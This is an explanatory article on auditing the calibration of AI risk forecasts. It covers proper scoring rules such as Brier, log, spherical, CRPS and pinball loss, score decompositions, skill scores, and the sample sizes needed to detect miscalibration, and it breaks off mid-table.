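# Auditing the calibration of AI risk forecasts with proper scoring rules

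## What it means to audit a risk forecast made by AI

An audit of AI risk forecasts tests whether the probabilities that an AI system puts on wars, epidemics, cyberattacks and similar events should be believed. A single event is rarely enough to tell. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters put a 5% chance on an AI solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists this among the forecasts that underestimated AI progress. But a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so an AI solution alone would not refute the 5%. Even if a forecaster's 5% figures are exactly right, one in twenty of those events will still happen. A year without a solution would not confirm the 5% either, because that outcome is almost as likely if the true chance is 1%, and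 it would not rule out 30%.

How to audit AI forecasts has become a practical question. AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament that ended in September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported. An investor in Mantic, the London startup that came second, says companies and government agencies have already integrated its AI into their work (CNA, *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting*, 2026).

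### Calibration

Calibration can be tested only on a collection of forecasts, because it is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an AI gives a 5% probability to each of two hundred events, about ten should happen. If forty happen, the 5% forecasts were too low as a group, although nobody can identify which individual forecasts were at fault. The events also need to be reasonably independent of one another. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts regard the many underestimates of AI progress since 2022 as one large failure with a common cause, which would make them much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

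Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a broader definition that also covers forecasts of different sizes. Write p for each forecast and y for each outcome, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecasts are calibrated on a set of n events if

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ

The probabilities add up to the number of events that happened. Their sum is the number of events to expect, but it doesn't show which events will occur.

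Whether an AI's forecasts are calibrated can depend on which set of them is checked. Suppose an AI gives forty events a 5% probability each and ten others 20% each, so that the probabilities add up to four. If four events happen, all from the 5% group, the total is exactly right. But the 5% group has produced twice as many events as forecast, and the 20% group has produced none instead of two. (Luck could easily cause such gaps in groups this small.) Because the total can match when the groups don't, people often use "calibration" in the narrower sense of agreement between forecasts and outcomes within each group of events given the same probability.

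Even the narrower sense can be too coarse for someone who has to pay for the damage. Suppose an insurer covers a hundred facilities against cyberattack, each with a forecast of 10%. An attack costs 1 million dollars at ninety of the facilities and 100 million at the other ten, so the insurer expects losses of 109 million. Ten attacks happen, so the forecasts pass the calibration check. But if all ten hit the expensive facilities, the insurer owes 1 billion. Höltgen proves that expected and actual totals agree when the forecasts are calibrated on every set of events with equal stakes. Within each such set, the forecasts add up to the number of events, so multiplying either by the shared stake gives the same total. This condition is demanding for risk forecasts because the most costly events tend to be a small part of any list of questions.

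On Höltgen's view of probability, an auditor tests the method behind a forecast by its results over many cases. Höltgen argues that events have no true probability to compare the forecast with, because every probability is the output of a method that selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number. For example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably from statistics on women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who sorted women by other features could have given her a different figure, and both figures could be calibrated over the women in question. A reader who believes in objective chances can accept the same kind of audit, since nobody can directly observe the chance of most one-off events.

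### Telling likely events from unlikely ones

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose hackers break into five of a country's hundred water utilities each year, a base rate of 5%. An AI that forecasts 5% for every utility is calibrated but nearly useless to an official with a limited budget, because its forecasts don't show where to send engineers. A better AI might forecast 40% for ten utilities, four of which are broken into, and 1% for the other ninety, one of which is. It is also calibrated, or very nearly, and its forecasts show the official which ten utilities to protect first.

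Weather forecasting has long recognized that two calibrated forecasters can differ in how informative they are. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) compares a forecaster who always puts the chance of rain at 50% with one who gives only 0% or 100% and is always right. If it rains on half of all days, both are calibrated, but only the second distinguishes rainy days from dry ones. Statisticians call this quality resolution, among other names. An accurate forecaster needs both calibration and resolution. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes constructing accurate forecasts as keeping systematic mistakes low while making the information content high.

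The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns that some ways of training a model on outcomes alone may push it towards stating base rates. A developer could then report excellent calibration for a system that has learned very little about the individual questions.

An AI can also be badly calibrated but separate events perfectly, for example by putting 30% on every event that later happens and 20% on every event that does not. A user who notices the pattern can correct for it by reading 30% as yes and 20% as no. No such correction works for the constant 5%, because it doesn't distinguish one utility from another.

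### Where AI forecasts come from

AI risk forecasts come from prompted language models, larger forecasting systems, and panels of language models that supply numbers for a risk model. An auditor needs to know which of these produced a figure, because the source determines what is being tested.

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. The simplest AI forecaster is an LLM given a question and a set of instructions, called the prompt. Wilson and Bash, of the forecasting platform Metaculus, published a typical prompt. It has the model write down the time left until the answer is known, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to "No" and a scenario that leads to "Yes". It also reminds the model that the world changes slowly most of the time, and asks it to end with a line in the form "Probability: ZZ%". The probability is therefore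 text like the rest of the answer, and nothing in the procedure ties it to a frequency. Xu and colleagues report that the confidence a model expresses in words correlates only weakly with accuracy, and that comparing several answers from the model works better.

A forecasting system combines one or more models with a program that directs them through a longer research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which one such system, from the company FutureSearch, was asked whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (helper processes that research parts of the question) and read 16 websites. After about five minutes it returned a probability of 7%. It explained that several conditions would all have to hold, including treatments that work against more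 than 200 viruses and a public willing to use nasal sprays regularly against a mild illness.

Many systems also aggregate several forecasts into one. The benefit depends on how much the forecasts' errors differ. According to Xu and colleagues, a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one that repeats them. Some developers have models from different firms investigate parts of a question and debate the answer, the Hindustan Times reports, and Mantic feeds its system paywalled data. The audit then applies to the whole system, including its models, prompts, data and rules for combining forecasts. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the earlier record strictly speaking belongs to a different forecaster.

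A risk model breaks a harm into steps and requires a number for each, such as how many groups attempt a certain cyberattack in a year, what share of attempts succeed, and how much damage a success causes. Risk analysts have long asked human experts for these numbers. With an LLM panel, the analyst instead questions several instances of a language model and combines their answers. If twenty groups each make one attempt a year and the panel puts the chance of success at 10%, the risk model yields two successful attacks a year. The 10% does not refer to any particular attack, even though the result looks like a forecast.

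### What the forecast is about

How a forecast can be audited depends more on what it predicts than on who or what made it. The easiest forecasts to audit are about events whose outcomes will become known. A well-formed question specifies a criterion and a date, and the forecaster may use only information from before the forecast. For example, one question in the Metaculus Cup asked whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. An auditor can wait for the answers to a batch of such questions, or save time by using questions whose outcomes are already known. Using known outcomes creates a problem that hardly arises with human experts, because the answer may be in the model's training data, or its search tool may find an article from after the event. Xu and colleagues treat both as leakage that undermines the evaluation.

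Some outcomes will be known too late to help an audit. The forecast about respiratory infections runs to 2040, and even then the answer may be unclear, since the FutureSearch system listed the lack of routine national surveillance of colds as an obstacle. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, so, as the Hindustan Times notes, it does not test forecasts over periods of years, which matter to many institutions.

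A latent quantity is a rate or probability in a risk model that no single event reveals, such as the 10% chance of success above, so a forecast of one never settles. One successful attack is consistent with a success rate of either 10% or 60%, and for the gravest risks there may be no attacks to count. An auditor can still test the forecaster indirectly with seed questions, whose answers the auditor knows and the forecaster does not. This assumes that skill on the seed questions carries over to the latent quantity.

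Questions about cause and effect raise a similar problem, since nobody observes what would have happened under a different policy. For these questions, the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game, as Astral Codex Ten describes. Researchers replay the game from a saved position with exactly one thing changed, measure the effect, and compare it with the AI's estimate. It is still unclear whether skill at forecasting a game is good evidence of skill at forecasting the world.

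The hardest forecasts to audit may be those that can influence the events they predict. If an AI puts 40% on an attack against a certain hospital, and the hospital repairs its network because of that figure, the attack may never happen. Over many such cases, the frequency of attacks would fall well below 40%, and the AI would look badly calibrated because people had acted on its forecasts. A forecast is performative if its publication or use changes the probability of what it predicts. Whether a forecast is performative depends partly on who sees it, since a sealed forecast can't affect the outcome but one given to a minister might. Mantic has worked for the British government, and its co-founder Toby Shevlane told the Hürriyet Daily News that AI forecasts are probably already having a small effect on financial markets, because customers use them in trading decisions.

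### What an audit consists of

To audit forecasts of events whose outcomes will become known, the auditor chooses questions without regard to how well the AI system is likely to do on them and fixes the version of the system under test. The system then gives a probability for every question before it can have access to the answer. Once the outcomes are known, the auditor grades the full set with a scoring rule, a formula that scores each probability against the outcome. The grade means little without a comparison, and the obvious one to start with is the base rate, since a system that cannot beat it is not worth paying for.

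Sellers of predictions often offer much weaker evidence than an audit would. *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, an investigation by the American watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), concerns Rhombus Power, whose chief executive said that its platform had forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine "months in advance almost to the day". According to POGO's sources, which included former employees, officials, emails and military assessments, the company often failed to deliver what it had advertised. Even if the Ukraine forecast was as good as the chief executive says, a list of successes omits the false alarms, and without those nobody can calculate how often the platform's warnings came true.

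Trading profits are better evidence than anecdotes, but they are not conclusive. One of the developers of Preseen, another forecasting startup, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to the Hindustan Times. But a trader chooses which bets to make and how much to stake, and needs an advantage over the market price only on those bets. Someone who wants to rely on a 5% forecast for an epidemic needs to know about the forecasts nobody bet on. Xu and colleagues therefore treat returns as a measure of decisions and hold that they cannot replace a score for the probabilities themselves.

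The choice of scoring rule also affects training. Developers already use scoring rules as rewards when training models, and a rule that favours overconfident or underconfident forecasts would train a model to produce them.

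## What proper scoring rules reward and how a score splits into parts

A badly chosen scoring rule tempts forecasters to report something other than what they believe. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that forecasters of his day could gain by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that would take this incentive away. For a yes/no event, with p for the forecast and y for the outcome (1 or 0), the modern version is

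Brier score = (p − y)²

An AI that puts 10% on a cyberattack scores 0.01 if no attack comes and 0.81 if one does. The auditor averages the scores over all questions, and lower is better. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so it gives twice these numbers and runs from 0 to 2. In his example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19, or about 0.095 in modern units. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21 in modern units.

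### Why an honest report does best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an attack has probability q but reports p. On that belief, the score will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report affects only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The other term, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no report can reduce it. An honest report therefore has the best expected score, which makes the Brier score proper. No other report does as well, which makes it strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea to I. J. Good in 1952 and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

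Absolute error, |p − y|, looks just as reasonable but isn't proper. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

Under absolute-error scoring, if a forecaster believes an event has a probability q below one half, the expected loss rises with the reported probability p, so the best report is zero. A forecaster who believes 10% expects a loss of 0.18 from reporting 10% but only 0.10 from reporting 0%. An AI scored this way would therefore do best to report 0% for every epidemic it thought had less than a 50% chance of occurring.

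Gneiting and Raftery used 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest to show how badly an improper rule can mislead. Each forecast came from five weather simulations. The typical error was about 1.55 times the spread of the simulations, so the forecasts were overconfident. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by different factors to see which earned the best average score. Under four proper rules, the best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41, so all four favoured wider forecasts. Under the linear score, an improper rule that for yes/no events equals 1 minus the absolute error, the best factor was 0.05. This factor made the forecasts so narrow that they usually missed the actual pressure.

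The proof of propriety assumes that forecasters want the best expected score. If only first place wins a prize, a contestant may prefer to exaggerate, because a bold forecast raises the chance of an exceptional score even though it worsens the expected score. People also differ in their attitude to uncertainty, and *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* argues that an auditor has to know this attitude before using a proper rule to learn what someone believes. The assumption may not apply to a language model, but its developer usually cares about the score, and under a proper rule the developer cannot expect to gain by shifting well-calibrated probabilities up or down before submitting them. The proof also assumes that q stays fixed as p varies, which is false for performative forecasts.

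### The log and spherical scores

Good's log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: ln p if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not. It is never positive, and values nearer zero are better. For comparison with the Brier score it is easier to reverse the sign and speak of a log loss. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects to lose

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

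more than with an honest report. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the log score is strictly proper too.

The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Geometry shows why it is proper. If the belief is drawn as an arrow with coordinates (q, 1 − q) and the report as an arrow with coordinates (p, 1 − p), the expected score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the arrows. This is greatest when they point the same way, which happens only if p equals q.

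The three rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Forecast for an event that happens | Brier score | Log loss | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.707 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 | 0.110 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

If the event happens, a forecast of 0.1% gets almost the same Brier or spherical score as a forecast of 1%. The log loss, however, grows by 2.3 each time the forecast shrinks by a factor of ten, and it is infinite for a forecast of 0%.

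Infinitely many other rules are proper, and they all have the same structure. McCarthy described it in 1956 for any finite number of outcomes, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), and Leonard Savage built a theory of subjective probability on such rules in 1971. When higher scores are better, an honest forecaster's expected score under a proper rule, plotted against the forecaster's belief q, is a convex curve, meaning it bends upwards like a bowl or runs straight. Someone who reports p while believing q gets the expected score at q on the straight line that touches the curve at p. A convex curve never falls below such a line, so a false report cannot have a higher expected score than an honest one. Conversely, any convex curve yields a proper rule. For the Brier score with its sign reversed, the curve is −q(1 − q).

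### Choosing a rule means choosing which errors matter

The more sharply the curve bends at a given probability, the more heavily the rule penalizes errors around it. In 1989, Schervish interpreted this in terms of the decisions people base on forecasts. Suppose an attack on a water utility would do $1 million of damage, and the utility can prevent it for $c million. It should pay if the probability of an attack is above c. If it pays and no attack comes, it has wasted $c million. If it doesn't pay and the attack comes, it loses $1 million when it could have spent $c million, so the mistake costs $(1 − c) million.

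These costs form a proper scoring rule, since an honest probability leads to the best decision at the threshold c. The rule is not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to all forecasts on the same side of c. Accuracy, the share of events that a forecaster calls correctly, is the special case with c at 50%, so forecasts of 1% and 49% get the same score. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, object to the use of accuracy in several studies of AI forecasting, because future events are random in a way that the contents of a photograph are not.

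Apart from some technical conditions and an added constant, every proper rule for yes/no events is a weighted sum of these costs over all thresholds. Write w(c) for the weight on threshold c. The loss is then

- the integral of (1 − c)w(c) from p to 1, if the event happens;
- the integral of c·w(c) from 0 to p, if it does not.

A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − p)² and p², the Brier score. A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives −ln p and −ln(1 − p), the log loss. A user who acts on a report of p instead of the belief q makes different decisions only at thresholds between p and q, so misreporting adds to the expected loss only at those thresholds.

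An auditor who chooses a scoring rule also chooses how much weight to give different people's decisions. The Brier score gives equal weight to a decision that depends on whether the risk exceeds 0.5% and one that depends on whether it exceeds 50%. But a government deciding whether to stockpile a vaccine may care only about the lower threshold.

A rule can be designed with the desired weights, but its label can mislead. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes two rules whose weights follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The paper describes one of them, Beta(2,8), as placing greater weight on errors at low probabilities. Its weight peaks at a threshold of 12.5% and falls to zero as the threshold approaches zero. Below about 1.6%, the weight is smaller than that of a Brier score scaled to the same total, so Beta(2,8)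 is less sensitive than the Brier score for very rare events.

### Rare events and the price of sensitivity

Suppose the true probability of an attack is 1% and an AI reports 0.1%. Anyone who relies on the AI will underestimate the risk tenfold. Yet the expected Brier score worsens by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. The expected log loss rises by about 0.014.

The two rules use different scales, so it helps to compare each figure with an ordinary error under the same rule. Reporting 40% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score and about 0.020 to the expected log loss. The tenfold underestimate is therefore less than a hundredth as bad as the ordinary error under the Brier score, but about two thirds as bad under log loss. The Brier score also penalizes reports of 0.1% and 1.9% equally, since both miss the true 1% by 0.9 percentage points. Log loss penalizes the underestimate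 about five times as much as the overestimate.

Rare events are still hard to audit with the log score, because nearly all of the evidence comes from the few that occur. With 100 independent questions and a true probability of 1% for each, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the AI that said 0.1% beats an honest forecaster under either rule. If one event does happen, the AI's log score is 2.3 worse than the honest forecaster's on that question and 0.009 better on each of the others.

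Under the log score, one confident miss can dominate an audit. If an AI puts 1% on each of 200 events and two of them happen, its log losses add up to 11.2. If a second AI puts 0.0001% on an event that happens, its loss on that one forecast is 13.8, more than the first AI's total. Under the Brier score, the loss on a single forecast can't exceed 1, and the first AI's 200 losses add up to 1.98.

Whether this severity is a fault depends on what caused the miss. If the AI really did assign a near-zero probability to a disaster that then happened, a user might have taken no precautions because of the forecast, and the auditor should want to know. But the same penalty can result from a program that misreads the last line of the model's answer or a person who records the wrong outcome. A sensible auditor therefore inspects the largest losses one by one before relying on the average.

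Clipping the probabilities is a common way to limit the log score's penalty. Turtel and colleagues raise every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% and lower every forecast above 99.9% to 99.9%, so the log score cannot fall below about −6.9. They note that this penalizes overconfidence at the low end less than the unclipped score would. Clipping also gives forecasts of 0.1% and 0.0001% the same score. This could hide the errors that matter in an audit of catastrophic risks, though it hardly matters for most political questions.

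Good observed that the difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another. If one AI's total log score is 3 points higher than another's, the outcomes were about 20 times as probable under the first AI's forecasts as under the second's. No reweighting of the other scores gives them this advantage.

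### Scoring numerical forecasts

Many risk forecasts concern a quantity, such as the number of cases in an epidemic, and not a yes/no event. Such a forecast is a whole distribution. Write F(z) for the stated probability that the quantity will be at most z, and y now for the value that occurs. The continuous ranked probability score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

where 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the quantity be at most z?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. For instance, suppose an AI puts 50% on 10 attacks and 50% on 30, and there are 10. Between 10 and 30 the AI gave a probability of 0.5 to something true, at a cost of 0.25 per unit, so the CRPS is 20 × 0.25 = 5 attacks. The score is in the same unit as the quantity. For a forecast that names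 a single number with certainty, it equals the absolute error, which here is a proper grade for the distribution.

The CRPS also gives credit for probability placed close to the value that occurs. A log score based on the forecast's density depends only on the density at that exact value, so an AI gets no credit for putting high probability on a neighbouring value. Gneiting and Raftery consider credit for closeness especially useful when a forecast has several separate peaks.

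People and language models often find it easier to state a few quantiles than a full distribution. The 90% quantile is the number that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. For a quantile at level α with stated value r, the pinball loss is

- α(y − r), if the outcome y is at or above r;
- (1 − α)(r − y), if it is below.

Suppose an AI gives 100 hospital admissions as its 90% quantile. Its pinball loss is 90 if there are 200 admissions and 10 if there are none. Raising the forecast by one admission adds 0.1 to the loss when the outcome is below the forecast and subtracts 0.9 when it is above. These changes balance when the outcome is nine times as likely to be below the forecast as above it, so the AI minimizes its expected loss by reporting its honest 90% quantile. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels.

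A similar rule scores intervals. For a 90% interval that leaves 5% on either side, the loss is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. This loss can reveal faults that are missed when coverage and width are checked separately. In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts per method, Gneiting and Raftery compared ways of producing 95% intervals for a quantity whose uncertainty varied. One method achieved 94.98% coverage with an average width of 3.79, while intervals from the true distribution achieved 95.01% with an average width of 4.00, so the first method looked slightly better. But its intervals shrank to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest, and its average loss was 10.64, compared with 9.55 for the true distribution.

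The choice between a yes/no question and a numerical one can matter as much as the choice of rule. Suppose two AIs both give a 90% chance that an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases, but one puts its 90% quantile at 5,000 cases and the other at 5 million. They get the same Brier score on the yes/no question, whatever the outcome. If the epidemic ends at 2,000 cases, the AI with the higher quantile is likely to have a far worse CRPS. Merrill, Lee and Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the choice of question type can reverse the ranking of models (*Is Capability a Liability?*, 2026).

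### Splitting the Brier score

An average score doesn't show whether a forecaster is badly calibrated or merely uninformative. The American meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two in 1973. Sort N forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group k contains nₖ forecasts of Pₖ, and the events in it happen with frequency fₖ. The algebra that proved the Brier score proper, with the observed frequency in place of the belief, gives the average score within the group as

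(Pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ)

Now average over the groups, each weighted by its share of the forecasts. The first term becomes the reliability term, which measures miscalibration, so that zero is best despite the name. The second depends only on the frequencies. Write ō for the overall frequency of events. Because the average of fₖ² equals ō² plus the variance of the fₖ between groups, the average of fₖ(1 − fₖ) is ō(1 − ō) minus that variance. Hence

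Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Suppose an AI assigns a 10% probability to each of 50 events, of which 10 happen, and 60% to each of another 50, of which 30 happen. The observed frequencies are 20% and 60%, and 40% of all the events happen. Only the 10% forecasts are miscalibrated, so reliability is ½ × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.005. Each group's frequency is 20 percentage points from the overall frequency, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.040. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240. The Brier score is 0.005 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.205.

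Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each part is also a difference between scores. If the AI had forecast the observed frequencies, 20% and 60%, it would have scored 0.200. If it had forecast 40% every time, it would have scored 0.240. Miscalibration therefore raised its score by 0.005, from 0.200 to 0.205, and separating likely from unlikely events could have lowered the score by up to 0.040, from 0.240 to 0.200.

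Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score splits in this way, but the relative sizes of the parts depend on the rule. For the same 100 forecasts, the log loss splits into 0.022 for reliability, 0.086 for resolution and 0.673 for uncertainty. The reliability term, which measures miscalibration, is about a quarter as large as the resolution term, compared with an eighth under the Brier score.

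Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can repair reliability but not resolution. The repair works only if the same errors persist in new forecasts. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, a split calculated from a sample overstates how good a score such a correction could achieve.

The warning is most serious when the groups are small. If an AI gives 100 events 100 different probabilities, each group contains one event and each frequency is 0 or 1. The calculated resolution is then perfect and the calibration part equals the whole Brier score, even if the AI chose its probabilities at random. Auditors usually sort forecasts into bins to avoid this, as they do for the expected calibration error. But a bin from 0 to 10% ignores the difference between forecasts of 1% and 9%, and as Siegert explains, the three parts then no longer add up exactly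 to the score of the original forecasts.

### Comparing scores and measuring skill

A forecaster can be worse calibrated than another and still get a better score. In the example above, a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would score a worse 0.240, compared with 0.205 for the miscalibrated AI. The AI scored better because its resolution more than made up for its calibration error.

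We can learn almost nothing about an AI from an average Brier score of 0.05 if the developer doesn't describe the questions. If 1% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who says 0% every time gets a score of 0.01. On a list of fair coin tosses, no honest forecaster can expect a score below 0.25. The difference comes from the uncertainty term, which depends only on the questions. Gneiting and Raftery stress that scores are directly comparable only if the forecasters answered exactly the same questions.

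Skill scores reduce this problem by comparing the forecaster with a reference forecast on the same questions. For the Brier score,

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score)

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, the reference has a skill of 0, and forecasts worse than the reference have negative skill. Against the constant 40% forecast, the AI in the example has a skill of 1 − 0.205/0.240, or about 0.15. The forecaster who always says 0% has a skill of −0.01 against a constant 1% forecast, despite the impressive raw score.

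The skill score depends on the reference forecast. The usual choice is the overall frequency of events, but as Brier noted, nobody knows it in advance, so a real forecaster would have to estimate it from earlier records. It can also be too easy to beat. Siegert examined forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, when temperatures were clearly rising. The forecasts had an average CRPS of 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.22 for the long-run distribution of temperatures and 0.18 for a simple forecast based on the previous summer. Their skill was 0.37 against the long-run distribution but only 0.23 against the simple forecast. An AI that predicts armed conflict should likewise have to beat a forecast that last year's wars will continue.

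Skill scores give forecasters a small incentive to misreport. Gneiting and Raftery note that these scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. The reference score varies with the outcomes, so dividing by it gives the same error more weight for some sets of outcomes than for others. Murphy showed that for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. An auditor can avoid the problem altogether by subtracting the reference score instead of dividing by it, because the forecaster's report doesn't affect the amount subtracted.

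Even skill is not fully comparable between sets of questions, since some events are harder to predict than others. For AI forecasters, Yang and colleagues use prediction market prices as the reference, which also gives some idea of how hard the questions were. Their models see the market price before they answer, so a model that repeats it has a skill of zero. The market price is a much tougher reference than the base rate. If the base rate scores 0.21 on a set of questions and the market scores 0.12, an AI that scores 0.13 has a skill of 0.38 against the base rate and −0.08 against the market.

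## How much evidence it takes to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated

Luck can make a calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated, or hide the faults of a miscalibrated one. An auditor can rule out luck only with enough questions whose answers are known, which can mean thousands when the events are rare.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram. The auditor sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots one point for each bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means that events in that bin happened more often than forecast.

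The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If bin k has nₖ of the N forecasts, an average forecast of Pₖ and an observed frequency of fₖ, then

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |fₖ − Pₖ|

The AI from the last section put 10% on 50 events, of which 10 happened, and 60% on another 50, of which 30 happened. The gaps are 10 percentage points and zero, so the ECE is 0.05.

The choice of bins can greatly change the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose an AI assigns a 1% probability to each of 100 events and 9% to each of another 100, and five events happen in each group. In a single bin from 0 to 10%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 5%, so the ECE is zero. With a boundary at 5%, each group is off by 4 percentage points and the ECE is 0.04. Narrower bins hide fewer of these opposite errors, but each bin holds fewer forecasts, so chance affects its observed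 frequency more. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that an estimate of the ECE must account for both problems.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an ECE above zero because of chance. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so a bin with too many events can't cancel one with too few. If a bin holds nₖ independent forecasts of p and p is exactly right, the average size of the gap between p and the observed frequency is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/nₖ). A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 300 questions spread evenly over ten bins can expect an ECE of about 0.06. With thirty bins it would be about 0.10, and with ten bins and 3,000 questions about 0.02.

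*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.12 and 0.40 for five leading models of the time on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. If the forecasts were spread evenly across ten bins, chance alone would be unlikely to produce even the 0.12, but it could account for a good part of it.

An auditor can estimate how much luck contributes to the ECE by drawing random outcomes as if the forecast probabilities were exactly right, calculating the ECE, and repeating this a thousand times. If the real ECE is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, luck is a poor explanation. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) used simulations to study how far binned estimates are from the true calibration error, and found that the best number of bins grows with the number of forecasts. *V-ECE* (2026) instead learns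 a correction to the forecasts from one part of the data and measures how much it helps on another part. A poor correction can only lower this estimate, so noise doesn't inflate it.

### A curve instead of bins

A reliability diagram can change drastically when the number of bins changes slightly. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows this with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, using nine, ten and eleven equal bins. The diagram with ten bins has a sharp spike near 25% that comes from a bin with few forecasts.

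The pool-adjacent-violators procedure uses the data to choose the bins, on the assumption that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often as events with lower ones. It puts the forecasts in order and starts with each outcome as its own group. Whenever a group has a lower frequency than the group before it, the procedure merges the two. Suppose the forecasts are 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and only the second and fifth events happen. The frequencies start as 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. The second and third groups merge into one with a frequency of one half. The fourth has a lower frequency, 0, so it merges with them too. The final curve is 0 for the first forecast, one third for the next three and 1 for the last.

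For a leading European weather model at Niamey, the procedure changed all forecasts between about 17% and 38% to 12.5%, and all those between about 40% and 81% to 48.1%. Subtracting the score of the corrected forecasts from the original score also gives a measure of miscalibration that doesn't require choosing bins. This measure corresponds to the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition. The European model had a Brier score of 0.266, of which miscalibration contributed 0.066. Without miscalibration, it would have scored 0.200 and beaten a constant forecast of the base rate, which scored 0.244.

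The curve doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of bins, but chance still affects it. In the five-forecast example, it jumps from 0 to 1 on almost no evidence. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would typically stray from it with the same number of forecasts. Only a curve that leaves the band is evidence of miscalibration. The band assumes that the questions are independent, or at least interchangeable.

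### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose an AI puts 1% on every event in a long list, and the auditor worries that the true rate is 2%. The auditor wants a test that wrongly accuses a calibrated AI at most 5% of the time and detects the doubled risk 80% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If p is the stated probability and q the true one, the number of independent questions needed is approximately

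n = [(1.645 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 √(q(1 − q))) / (q − p)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives:

| Stated probability | True probability | Questions needed | Events expected if the forecast is right | Events expected at the true rate |
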